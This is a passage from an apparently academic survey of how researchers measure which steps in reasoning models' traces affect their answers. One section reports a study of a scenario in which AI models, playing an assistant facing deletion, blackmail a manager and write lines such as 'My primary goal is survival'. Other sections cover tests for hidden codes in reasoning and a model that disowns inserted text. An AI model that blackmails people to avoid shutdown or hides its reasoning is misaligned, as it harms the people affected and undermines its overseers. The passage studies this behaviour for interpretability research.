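Larger units can capture the difference between calculating and checking. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed episode theory in the 1980s from recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. He divided each session into episodes, stretches of work with one purpose: reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan, or verifying. This let him describe how people managed their time. Students often chose an approach quickly and pursued it until time ran out, while an expert mathematician moved back and forth between episodes and dropped approaches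 that weren't working.

In the trace on 66666, one could treat sentences 13 and 14 as planning, 15 to 41 as carrying out the plan, and 42 to 63 as verifying, which puts the two multiplications by 4,096 in different episodes. But this division relies on the text even more than the eight categories do, since someone has to judge the purpose of twenty sentences at once. A person who talks through a check is usually still deciding whether to trust the answer, but a model may write the same words after its activations already strongly favour one answer, as Boppana and colleagues found with easy questions. Episode theory gives researchers a vocabulary for describing traces, but its success with people doesn't show that a model's computation has the same parts.

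Strategies are even larger units. An explanation that distinguishes counting digits from converting to decimal is short and easy to follow, but it does little to explain errors within a strategy, such as forgetting the leading zero.

### Does the unit change the findings?

In the same trace, the chance of a right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model moves towards 20, then rises sharply at sentence 13. Someone who treated sentences 6 to 13 as one unit would combine the fall with the rise and might conclude that the passage made little difference. The change in an answer's probability across a unit is always the sum of the changes at each sentence, so a larger unit gives the correct total but can hide large effects that cancel out.

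In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues measured what happens when researchers resample at fewer points. They compared estimated distributions of answers with much better estimates from 200 continuations at every token. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. Within ten tokens of a fork in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, with 30 continuations at each point, the results were:

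| Tokens between resampling points | Error near forks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.159 |
| 32–64 | about 0.16 |

They conclude that the widest spacings effectively miss the fork. The average sentence in Bogdan and colleagues' traces is 29 tokens long, which is close to that range. Resampling before and after a sentence would still show that the distribution had changed, unless two forks inside the sentence cancelled out, but it wouldn't show where. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, and the researchers resampled the study's reasoning model only between sentences. None of these studies ran the more direct test of scoring the same reasoning traces by token, sentence and paragraph to check whether the same passages scored highest.

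### Natural, learned or chosen units

The token is the strongest candidate for a single natural unit of a trace, because the architecture defines it as one forward pass and one random draw. But a list of tokens doesn't show that the choice between "number" and "first" matters because of the approach each word begins. Williams and colleagues' account of nested mechanisms also counts against a single natural unit.

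Researchers could instead let the data determine the units. *Forking Fast* uses a statistical method to divide each trace wherever the distribution of answers changes abruptly. Bogdan and colleagues used attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. In the trace on 66666, sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 are among those that get a lot of this attention, and they mark the start of stretches such as calculating the decimal value and noticing the conflict with 20.

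These methods reduce the need for human judgement, but their results depend on what researchers choose to track. If a model always gets a problem right, the distribution of answers never changes, so the whole trace becomes a single unit, however much reasoning it contains. Bogdan and colleagues averaged attention over each sentence before looking for boundaries, so their method can join sentences but cannot split one. They also acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it gets.

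It seems better to let the unit depend on the question. Tokens are suited to finding exactly where two runs diverged, and strategies to explaining why the answer was 19 and not 20. We still need a way to tell whether a coarse description is true or merely reads well.

### Testing a coarse description against a finer one

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, provides a test for coarse descriptions of a network. A description passes if changing one of its parts has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Researchers check this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which they first use the description to predict the result.

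Suppose a small network reads a base-16 number and gives the number of binary digits in one forward pass. Someone proposes that it calculates

4 × (number of base-16 digits − 1) + (binary digits in the first base-16 digit)

and that a particular group of activations holds the second term. For 66666, the formula gives 4 × 4 + 3 = 19. For the base-16 number 123, it gives 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. To test the proposal, researchers run the network on 123, copy that group of activations into a run on 66666, and leave everything else alone. The second term should now be 1, so the answer should be 4 × 4 + 1 = 17. Neither number has 17 binary digits, so the network would be unlikely to give this answer unless the proposal were at least roughly right. If the same thing happens with many pairs of numbers, the evidence justifies using the formula as a description of the network on inputs of that kind. A network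 that converted to decimal would also answer 19 for 66666, but it would have no reason to answer 17 after the swap.

Bogdan and colleagues cite this work for the idea that explanations can be at different levels, but they did not run the test on sentences. Their experiments show that some sentences affect the answer, which is weaker than showing that a description in sentences behaves like the network under every corresponding change.

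Extending the test to a whole trace would be much harder. In a single pass, researchers can look for a quantity at the same layer and position every time. In the trace on 66666, 419,430 appears in nine of the printed sentences, and in another run it might appear elsewhere or not at all. So the coarse description would have to specify which words and activations hold the decimal value in each run, and what happens in runs that never calculate it.

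The model could also undo the change. If researchers replaced 419,430 in sentences 32 and 33 with 291, the decimal value of hexadecimal 123, a description that includes only the conversion would predict the answer 9. But the model might redo the conversion, get 419,430 again, and answer 19. The prediction would then be wrong because the description left out the checking, even if it described the conversion correctly.

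Because the model samples its output, the description would have to predict how often each answer occurs, so every swap would need many continuations. Testing five quantities on 100 pairs of problems, with 100 continuations per swap, would take 50,000 continuations. If each continuation is half the length of an average trace, that comes to about 105 million tokens to test one coarse description.

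## Which steps matter to the answer, and can a reader tell?

Testing a whole description of a trace takes so much work that researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of which steps mattered to the answer. A step can matter in more than one way. In sentence 13 of the trace on 66666, the model proposes converting the number to decimal, and in sentence 23 it works out that 6 × 65,536 = 393,216. If someone deleted sentence 13 and left the other sentences alone, the calculations would presumably still lead to 19. But if someone restarted the model from just before sentence 13, it might never convert the number at all. The conversion can't work without the multiplication in sentence 23, but a model that has decided to convert will almost certainly do that multiplication.

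### Forcing an answer

The simplest test is forced answering. Bogdan and colleagues cut each trace off after every sentence and forced an answer 100 times, by adding text that introduces one. If Fᵢ is the distribution of forced answers after sentence i, then:

forced-answer importance = D(Fᵢ₋₁ ‖ Fᵢ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

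D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum covers every possible answer a. The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

This measures how much a sentence changes the answer the model would give if it had to answer immediately. Calculations scored highest in the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied. This is unsurprising, because a model in that position can do only a little more work on the results it already has.

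To find out when a model reaches its answer, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces from three models after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and recorded the model's confidence in it. In the traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition mathematics problems, confidence was usually close either to its level without a trace or to its level after the full trace. The largest rise at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B A4B's traces and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. After that sentence, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but the forced answer hardly changed.

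They call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. However, a forced answer shows only what the model would say if it stopped there. If the model continued from the same point several times, a check that found nothing in one run might find a mistake in another. Scalena and colleagues also dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their figures do not apply to easy questions.

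Forced answers also miss decisions that take effect later. At sentence 13 of the trace on 66666, no forced answer is correct, because the model has proposed a conversion but hasn't done it yet.

### Letting the model continue

Resampling gives a decision time to take effect. If Aᵢ is the distribution of final answers over many rollouts that start just after sentence i, then:

resampling importance = D(Aᵢ₋₁ ‖ Aᵢ)

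This method compares a model that is free to write any next sentence with one that has just written sentence i. The difference shows how much sentence i changed the answer the model was likely to reach.

Du and colleagues use the same kind of rollouts but track the probability of one chosen outcome. In reinforcement learning, the value V(s) is the probability of the outcome from prefix s, and Q(s, a) is the probability once step a has been added. The advantage of the step is the difference:

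A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The outcome can be either the correct answer or the trace's final answer. Du and colleagues mostly use the final answer, which they call self-advantage, because it concerns what the model did, whether or not that answer was correct.

In one of their examples, a model is solving a competition geometry problem. At step 220 it wonders whether it made an error in the problem setup, and at step 305 it wonders whether the error is in the coordinates of point A. The earlier step did not change the chance of the final answer at all. The later one uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, so its advantage was 0.42. If we treat all other answers as a single outcome, the resampling importance of the later step is:

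0.52 × ln(0.52 / 0.94) + 0.48 × ln(0.48 / 0.06) ≈ 0.69

The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A step that lowered the chance from 94% to 52% would have an advantage of −0.42 and a divergence of 0.43. The divergence is positive in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a step made the answer more or less likely.

Du and colleagues also object that the divergence counts shifts among answers other than the one being explained. Suppose that half of all rollouts on 66666 end in 19 both before and after some step, but that the step changes the share of 20 from 40% to 10% and the share of 18 from 10% to 40%. The divergence would be about 0.42 nats, although the step had no effect on the chance of 19. This is a problem for someone who wants to know why the model answered 19, but less of one for someone who wants to know which steps changed the model's likely answers, since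 this step clearly did.

### Telling a change from noise

These quantities are estimates. With 50 rollouts, a proportion near one half has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, and the difference between two such proportions has a standard error of about 0.10. The rise of 0.42 in the geometry trace is far too large to be noise. But a single trace can have hundreds of steps, so testing each one separately would produce many false positives. Du and colleagues calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.1 four times out of five would take about 392 rollouts on each side of the step.

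They therefore assume that the probability stays level for stretches of the trace and jumps at a few steps, called changepoints. They can then pool rollouts across a stretch, so 25 steps with 50 rollouts each give 1,250 rollouts. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1 and can trace the change to that step alone.

To check the method, they split the rollouts into halves, picked out consequential steps using one half, and retested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps held up, compared with 10–36% when they tested steps one at a time. In simulations, however, the method found only about half of the probability jumps of 0.15. When the probability rose steadily over five steps, it attributed the whole rise to a single step in 81% of simulations. Du and colleagues found signs of gradual change in about 13% of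 the thinking traces they examined, and Macar and colleagues found the same sort of slow build-up in hinted traces.

### Steps the model would have written anyway

If a model resamples from just before the multiplication in sentence 23, it will usually write the multiplication again. The sentence's advantage will therefore be close to zero even though the conversion depends on it, as with the steps in Du and colleagues' logical expression.

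Du and colleagues consider a zero correct here because we learn nothing new from the step about where the model was heading. That is reasonable if the aim is to find turning points, but an account of how the model reached its answer also has to include the steps it was bound to take.

Bogdan and colleagues deal with the problem by discarding rollouts in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one:

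counterfactual importance = D(Aᵢ₋₁, given a different sentence i ‖ Aᵢ)

To compare meanings, they use a small language model that turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is below 0.8. That threshold was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements. One replacement for sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". The filter should discard it because it proposes the same thing as the original sentence.

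Du and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two kinds of comparison. If π is the probability that the model writes step a at that point, then:

advantage over other steps = A(s, a) / (1 − π)

Suppose a model writes a step 90% of the time, and gets the right answer 95% of the time with it and 45% of the time without it. Before the step, its chance of the right answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The step's advantage, the amount it raises that chance, is only 0.05, too small to count as consequential. Compared with the alternatives, however, the step raises the chance by 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.50.

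Plain resampling makes predictable steps look less important than they are. If most of the replacement sentences match the original, the two distributions being compared are nearly the same, so the divergence between them has to be small. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling may overestimate the importance of such steps, but it seems to underestimate it.

The filter makes estimates less precise, especially for the same predictable steps. In the example above, only about 10 of 100 rollouts would contain a different step, so the estimate of 45% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than 10 such rollouts. If the model always writes the same step, there is nothing to compare it with. Du and colleagues did not use the filtered version in their experiments because they think it is hard to decide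 which sentences count as different. A small embedding model might well rate "the answer is 19" and "the answer is 20" as similar, although they give different answers.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue and applied the filter, calculations no longer ranked highest. Among the common sentence types, those that made plans or managed uncertainty had the highest counterfactual importance. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. This is probably because planning sentences determine which calculations the model will do, and the calculations then follow more or less automatically. However, calculations produced fewer different replacements than plans did, so their scores are based on less data.

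In the trace on 66666, sentence 13 scored highest, and the chance of a right answer was still falling at sentence 12. A reader could easily credit sentence 12 instead, because it introduces a check of the answer 20 and mentions both converting the number and looking for a leading zero. One of the five printed replacements for sentence 13 gives the first digit in binary, 0110. That fact solves the problem, yet the run ended in a wrong answer. A single run proves little, but a reader comparing this replacement with the original sentence 13 would probably have expected the original to fail.

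A step can also affect later steps. Bogdan and colleagues measure this as the change in the chance that a later sentence, or one like it, will appear:

importance of i for j = P(j appears, given i) − P(j appears, given a different sentence i)

In their example, a model tries to work out how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. The answer is 90, but the model counts one 4 too few and gets 89. Stating this result raised the chance of the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24, which in turn made several later checks more likely. The earlier sentence that added up the 4s incorrectly lowered the chance of a later check of the hundreds digits by 0.22. None of the checks corrected the answer, so a measure of each sentence's effect on the final answer alone could miss these effects.

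### What the advantage measurements found

Du and colleagues applied their method to 180 mathematics problems, with ten responses to each from three Qwen3 models. These models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long trace before they respond. They ran most of the experiments with this mode off, but also studied traces from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with it on.

Consequential steps made up only about 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. They were more common on hard problems. Responses to recent competition problems nearly always had at least one, while many responses to easy problems had none.

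Du and colleagues' ranking of step types only partly matches Bogdan and colleagues'. With thinking mode off, the most often consequential steps in correct responses managed uncertainty or checked earlier work. With it on, they were calculations and steps that managed uncertainty. Managing uncertainty ranks high in both studies, but calculations and checks rank much higher in Du and colleagues' study. The studies used different models and divided traces differently. Bogdan and colleagues also averaged the size of the effects, while Du and colleagues counted how many steps passed a threshold. It would be unwise to treat either ranking as a general fact about reasoning models until someone applies both measures to the same traces.

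In responses that ended in wrong answers, the steps that most often mattered were those that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that a model with thinking mode off often produces a wrong answer at the end instead of building up to it. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59% of its wrong answers gradually and 24% in a sudden jump.

Du and colleagues also tracked how the chance of a correct answer changed over each response. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of responses in which a correct answer was likely from the first step to the last from 24% to 61%. With thinking mode off, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised that share from 25% to 39%. They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

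That is too strong a claim for thinking mode, because the value at the first step already reflects everything the model is about to write. The result does still show that few successes depended on a lucky step partway through.

Part of the rise may also come from the choice of traces. Du and colleagues excluded thinking traces of more than 600 steps, about 19% of the total, and many of those probably came from problems that were hard for the model. But even if none of the excluded traces had been likely to succeed from the start, the share would still be about 49%, twice the figure with thinking mode off.

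In the experiment with personal anecdotes, a cue in the writer's favour cut the share of traces with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. Consequential steps also became much rarer in the 37 of 100 anecdotes where the model had sided with the writer even without the cue. The cue seems to have settled the answer in advance, whether or not it changed that answer. Du and colleagues saw little difference in the five cases where the model resisted the cue, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

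### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence at one point doesn't stop the model from expressing the same idea later. If a rollout replaces sentence 13 but the model still proposes a decimal conversion three sentences later, the rollout provides little evidence of what would happen without the conversion.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience. They resample from the position of a sentence and look through the new text for the sentence most similar to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until no close match appears. The resilience of the sentence is the number of times the idea came back. They then define a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++, using only rollouts in which the idea is absent from that point on:

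counterfactual++ importance = D(Aᵢ₋₁, given no sentence like i from there on ‖ Aᵢ)

They used both measures to study blackmail in a scenario adapted from Lynch et al. (2025). A model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that a manager named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm, that only Kyle can cancel the wipe, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which seems to state the model's motive.

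Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence. In all four models, sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001–0.003 nats. If two outcomes are equally likely, 0.003 nats corresponds to a change of about four percentage points in their probabilities. Planning sentences had more effect. All types of sentence had scored similarly on the ordinary counterfactual measure, which Macar and colleagues attribute to ideas returning later in the trace.

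The low score is more convincing because the self-preservation label covered sentences describing plans with an emphasis on survival, as well as empty declarations. Inserting new sentences about self-preservation also had almost no effect.

The higher score for plans is harder to interpret, because counterfactual++ keeps only rollouts in which the idea never returns, and these may differ from the others in more than the missing sentence. Suppose the removed sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle by email. In a rollout that never mentions anything similar, the model probably took another course, so the rollout will rarely end in blackmail. The plan would then get a high score even if something else led the model both to write it and to carry it out. Selection seems less likely to mislead for self-preservation, because rollouts that never mentioned survival ended in much the same way as the rest.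 To hide a large effect, selection would have had to cancel it almost exactly.

The experiment doesn't test whether the model was trying to survive. Removing a sentence about survival from the trace leaves the threat of a wipe in the prompt, along with an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. If these drive the blackmail, the sentence might accurately report the motive and still have no effect of its own. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it is not definitive, since they did not look inside the models and the internal processes might not match the text. They still regard it as evidence against self-preservation, because the model's behaviour did not change when it turned its attention to survival. They also suggest that the sentences are rationalisations written after the fact. The data are equally compatible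 with a motive that was influencing the model before it put that motive into words.

### Can a reader pick out the important steps?

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would be very useful to find the important steps by reading. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They gave judges, models with no special training, the problem, the full response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. They also trained other models, called critics, on the results of resampling.

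Du and colleagues scored both by PR-AUC, which measures how well a ranking puts the consequential steps ahead of the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To find a realistic maximum, called the noise ceiling, they used the estimates from half the rollouts to predict labels based on the other half, which gave about 0.6.

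The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. The critics did better, but mostly on responses that ended in wrong answers:

| Score on new responses | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC of the critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling | 61–62% | 72% |

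A trained critic's few most confident choices are about as good as the data allow when a response ends in a wrong answer, but most of them are wrong when the answer is right. Larger critics were not much better than small ones.

Du and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap. In wrong responses, the consequential step is often the one where the model states its final answer, which is easy to spot. An obvious mistake may also be easier to recognise than the idea that made a solution work. The gap also depends on which outcome is used to measure advantage. When they measured advantage towards the correct answer instead of the answer the trace reached, detection was harder overall, but relative to chance the critics did at least as well on right answers as on wrong ones.

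Readers are also likely to struggle for a more basic reason, which is that a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have done, and the trace doesn't include the alternatives. In the geometry example, a reader could see from the text that one check found a wrong sign and the other found nothing, but not that the model would have reached the same answer about half the time without the check that found the wrong sign. If the figure had been 90%, the same words would have mattered much less.

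Another way to define importance depends less on alternatives. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if the model can't reach the correct answer once they remove it and keep the rest. They look for the shortest selection of steps, which they call the core, that meets two conditions:

- The model gives the right answer in at least four of five attempts after reading only those steps.
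- The model finds the selected text reasonably likely, given the problem. This rules out a core that merely states the answer.

They searched for cores by removing steps one at a time, in an order set by one of three methods. One used gradients to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, another used Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement of the text, and the third was random. They tested five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. The gradient method gave the smallest cores in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem set, with 18–31% of the steps searched. The cores based on Gemini's judgement contained 31–43% and were larger than the random ones in every combination. The search procedure may partly explain this, since the random method considered every step for removal, while the other two first selected steps that seemed influential.

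Under this definition, a planning sentence such as sentence 13 could well be removable, because the calculations after it would remain. Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort the core steps by function, but the results were inconclusive.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether an important step can be recognised without seeing what comes after it. They used equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would be right half the time. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, even when given the preceding text. Probes trained on the activations of the model that wrote the trace were right at least 80% of the time. They conclude that the activations contain information about importance that the text alone is probably not enough to reveal.

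The comparison favours the probes in some ways. They were trained on thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini had only instructions, and the labels came from the gradient method, which, like the probes, uses the network's internals. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to check whether the source of the labels mattered. They also trained classifiers that read only text, and their results fell between those of Gemini and the probes.

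The text of the trace seems to contain information about which steps matter. When a different model read the same trace, a probe on that model's activations identified the important steps about as well as a probe on the original model's. The second model had only the text, so a sufficiently capable reader can apparently extract this information, even though Gemini could not when asked.

This does not necessarily conflict with the poor results of Du and colleagues' critics, which are also trained models that read another model's trace. When important steps are rare, a probe with 80% accuracy on a balanced set can still flag mostly unimportant steps. If 2% of steps were important, and the probe classified 80% of both kinds correctly, only about 8% of the steps it flagged would be important, which is close to the critics' result on right answers. The studies also define importance differently.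 To judge whether a step is removable, a reader has to work out what the rest of the solution needs, mostly from the problem and the text. To judge its advantage, the reader also has to predict how that particular model would have continued without it.

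## Do edits to a trace show what happens without the edit?

Resampling lets the model write its own replacement for a step. Researchers can also edit the trace directly, which takes far less computing power and lets them choose exactly what changes. In sentence 23 of the trace on 66666, the model calculates that 6 × 65,536 = 393,216. Researchers could change the product to 193,216 and let the model continue. If the model uses the wrong product from then on, its total will be 219,430, which has 18 binary digits.

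If the model answers 19 anyway, it may have had another way to reach the answer without the product. Or it may have read the wrong product, found that it didn't fit, and recalculated it. In that case the model was relying on its trace, but the edited run contains a repair that the original run didn't. The answer can also stay the same when the model accepts the edit. With a product of 293,216, the total would be 319,430, which still has 19 binary digits.

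Researchers edit a trace to learn what a step did in the original run. They can learn this from the edited run only if the model processes the altered text much as it would have processed text it wrote itself.

### Four early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this work in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which used four kinds of edit and appeared before the first reasoning models.

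| Edit | Procedure | Usual reading if the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the trace short and make the model answer | The later steps had no effect |
| Inserted mistake | Put a wrong step into the trace and let the model continue | The answer did not depend on that step |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first part of the trace and let the model continue | The exact wording held no hidden information |
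| Filler | Replace the trace with dots | The answer did not depend on what the trace said |

The tests don't fully support these readings. If a model gives the same answer when its trace is truncated or replaced with filler, it can reach that answer without the missing text, but it may still have used that text in the original run.

The paraphrase test, which has a more careful rationale, checks whether a model hides part of its reasoning in its choice of words. If it did, rewording the first half of the trace would destroy the hidden part, and the model would have to work it out again. The share of runs that reached the original answer should then have stayed level or fallen as Lanham and colleagues reworded more of the trace. Instead, it rose smoothly for most tasks, which is good evidence against a hidden code in the models they tested.

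### Models that repair their traces

Reasoning models usually recover from edits to their traces. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They edited each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations from each edited trace. Some edits added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Others replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of a trace about something else. In most cases the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight continuations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

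The continuations also show that an edited run differs from a normal run in more than the edited step. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences express doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Even a correct step could cause this rise if another model had written it. In one example, the inserted step correctly split a three-digit number into 500 plus a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait", checked the step, and concluded that it was right. Repairs could also be long. Inserting Wikipedia text made the rest of the trace at least 50% longer on average in every model.

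Von Recum and colleagues call doubt a central recovery mechanism. To test this, they added "Wait" after each edit in a set of logic problems. For edits 10% of the way through the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems the models usually solved by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated trace, but by only about one point when it was a wrong step. The models already recovered from nearly all the wrong steps, so they had little room to improve. The results support a large role for doubt when a model has lost track of the problem, but its role in fixing ordinary mistakes remains uncertain.

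Paraphrasing the whole trace up to a given point removed many of its expressions of doubt, and the model continued in the same more confident style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. It also solved fewer problems than after any other edit. A model may check its work less when its earlier text sounds sure, so a change in the answer after a paraphrase is not a sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven of the nine models, but the other two wrote traces more than three times as long as before, though the paper's abstract suggests that paraphrasing always shortened them.

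### What an unchanged answer hides

If a model repairs an inserted mistake, its final answer will be the same as if it had ignored the trace. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a study from Brown University, looked at what happens in between. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing, changed one number in the working, and let the model continue. Two people then sorted 60 of the continuations:

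- In 44, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 2, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.
- In 6, it added an unnecessary step that made the numbers come out right.
- In 8, it reasoned with the wrong number but gave the right answer anyway.

Under the usual scoring, 58 of the 60 traces would count as unfaithful because the answer did not change, but only the last 14 look like justifications of an answer the model already had. The usual scoring also treats corrections and carried errors as opposites, although in both cases the model seems to be using the text of the trace.

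These numbers are rough because the 60 continuations came from only five addition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 66.6% of all 3,072 continuations as corrections and 11.7% as carried errors. Corrections are also ambiguous, because the model may have checked the sum at that point, or it may have already computed a final answer that the altered number would not lead to.

A model may also resist an edit without mentioning it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models choices such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always chose the same option. They then inserted the start of some reasoning for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted view in 48.6% of cases. When asked afterwards whether any of its text had been inserted, it answered yes for about 35% of the altered texts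 and none of the unaltered ones. In a quarter of all cases, it resisted the insertion but then claimed the text as its own.

The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect only a strong preference for one option, rather than recognition that the text wasn't the model's own. They also had to put the reasoning in the visible reply, because outsiders can't edit this model's hidden trace. Still, a model's failure to mention an edit is poor evidence that the edit left its behaviour otherwise unchanged.

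### Edits the model could have written

One remedy is to use replacements that the model could plausibly have written itself. Macar and colleagues call these on-policy edits, and all others off-policy. They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing by inserting sentences that might discourage the model. These sentences expressed doubts or ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or other options, suggested a pause, or questioned the current approach.

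The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' traces and from the same model's traces in other contexts. For on-policy edits, they stopped the trace at a chosen point and had the model generate a batch of next sentences. They kept those close enough in meaning to the kind they wanted, such as an expression of doubt.

Most of the off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail or expose someone. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, up to a 100% reduction for some targets. A reduction that large was not typical, but the general pattern was the same at randomly chosen points in the trace. Sentences written by an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities also had less effect than resampled ones.

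Macar and colleagues also classified the model's immediate response to each inserted sentence, using the 128 characters on either side of it. The model could carry on as before, acknowledge the sentence without changing its plan, or change its plan. The table includes their results for mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
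|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Researchers | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other contexts | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones, but it changed its plan nearly as often after one kind as the other. Most of the difference was in how often it acknowledged the sentence. This difference was much smaller than the difference in final outcomes.

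The final outcome depends on everything the model writes after the edit, whereas the local measure covers only the next twenty or so words and ignores the direction of the change. In one trace, the model was considering that only Kyle could start the wipe, because the wipe required his passcode. The researchers inserted a sentence asking whether this was really the right approach. The model then considered telling others about Kyle's behaviour to get him removed, which counts as a plan shift but is hardly a shift towards restraint. Off-policy edits may have produced many shifts like this one. They may also have produced shifts towards restraint that the model later reversed. Following the plan through the rest of each trace could distinguish these explanations.

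The ranking was different on mathematics problems, where the model ignored resampled sentences most often and changed its plan most often after handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to accept outside corrections in mathematics. Another possibility is that a resampled sentence often fits what the model was about to do, so nothing visibly changes. Either way, the advantage of on-policy edits in the blackmail scenario may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

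### The cost of staying on-policy

A weakness of on-policy edits is that they test only what the model was already likely to write. If a model almost never expresses doubt at some point in a trace, a batch of samples will contain no doubtful sentence to insert there. The average effect of doubt then comes mostly from contexts where the model was already likely to express it, and these may be the contexts where a little more doubt is enough to change the rest of the trace.

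This objection is weaker for comparisons at a single point. All the candidate sentences follow the same text, so the activations before them are the same, and only random draws determine which candidate appears. A doubtful sentence therefore can't be a sign of a hidden leaning that the other candidates lacked. In this respect, resampling resembles a randomised experiment. But the sentences may differ in more than doubt. In one resampled sentence, the model dismissed a particular plan as speculative, while a typical handwritten sentence was just "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The resampled sentence may have worked better because it was more specific, not because the model wrote it.

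Rare alternatives are harder to test, because a sentence with a one in a thousand chance of appearing has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a batch of 100. Although such sentences matter little to an explanation of what the model usually does, they matter to someone who wants to know whether a single remark could have prevented a blackmail attempt. Only an off-policy edit can test that with a reasonable amount of compute, and it may show how the model reacts to an unexpected sentence instead of how the remark would have affected the model if it had come up in the model's own reasoning.

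### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues wanted to know whether a written reasoning chain causes the answer or justifies it after the fact. They chose three-digit addition because a model might manage it either way. To make the runs comparable, they generated 256 traces with identical wording and different numbers. For 111 + 435, the working was:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

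Changing the second 511 to 611 tested whether the model used the written number to compute the next sum. The model should have produced 641 if it used that number and 541 if it had the result from elsewhere. It followed the altered number in only 21.1% of the traces. Across five such steps, the average was 39.3%.

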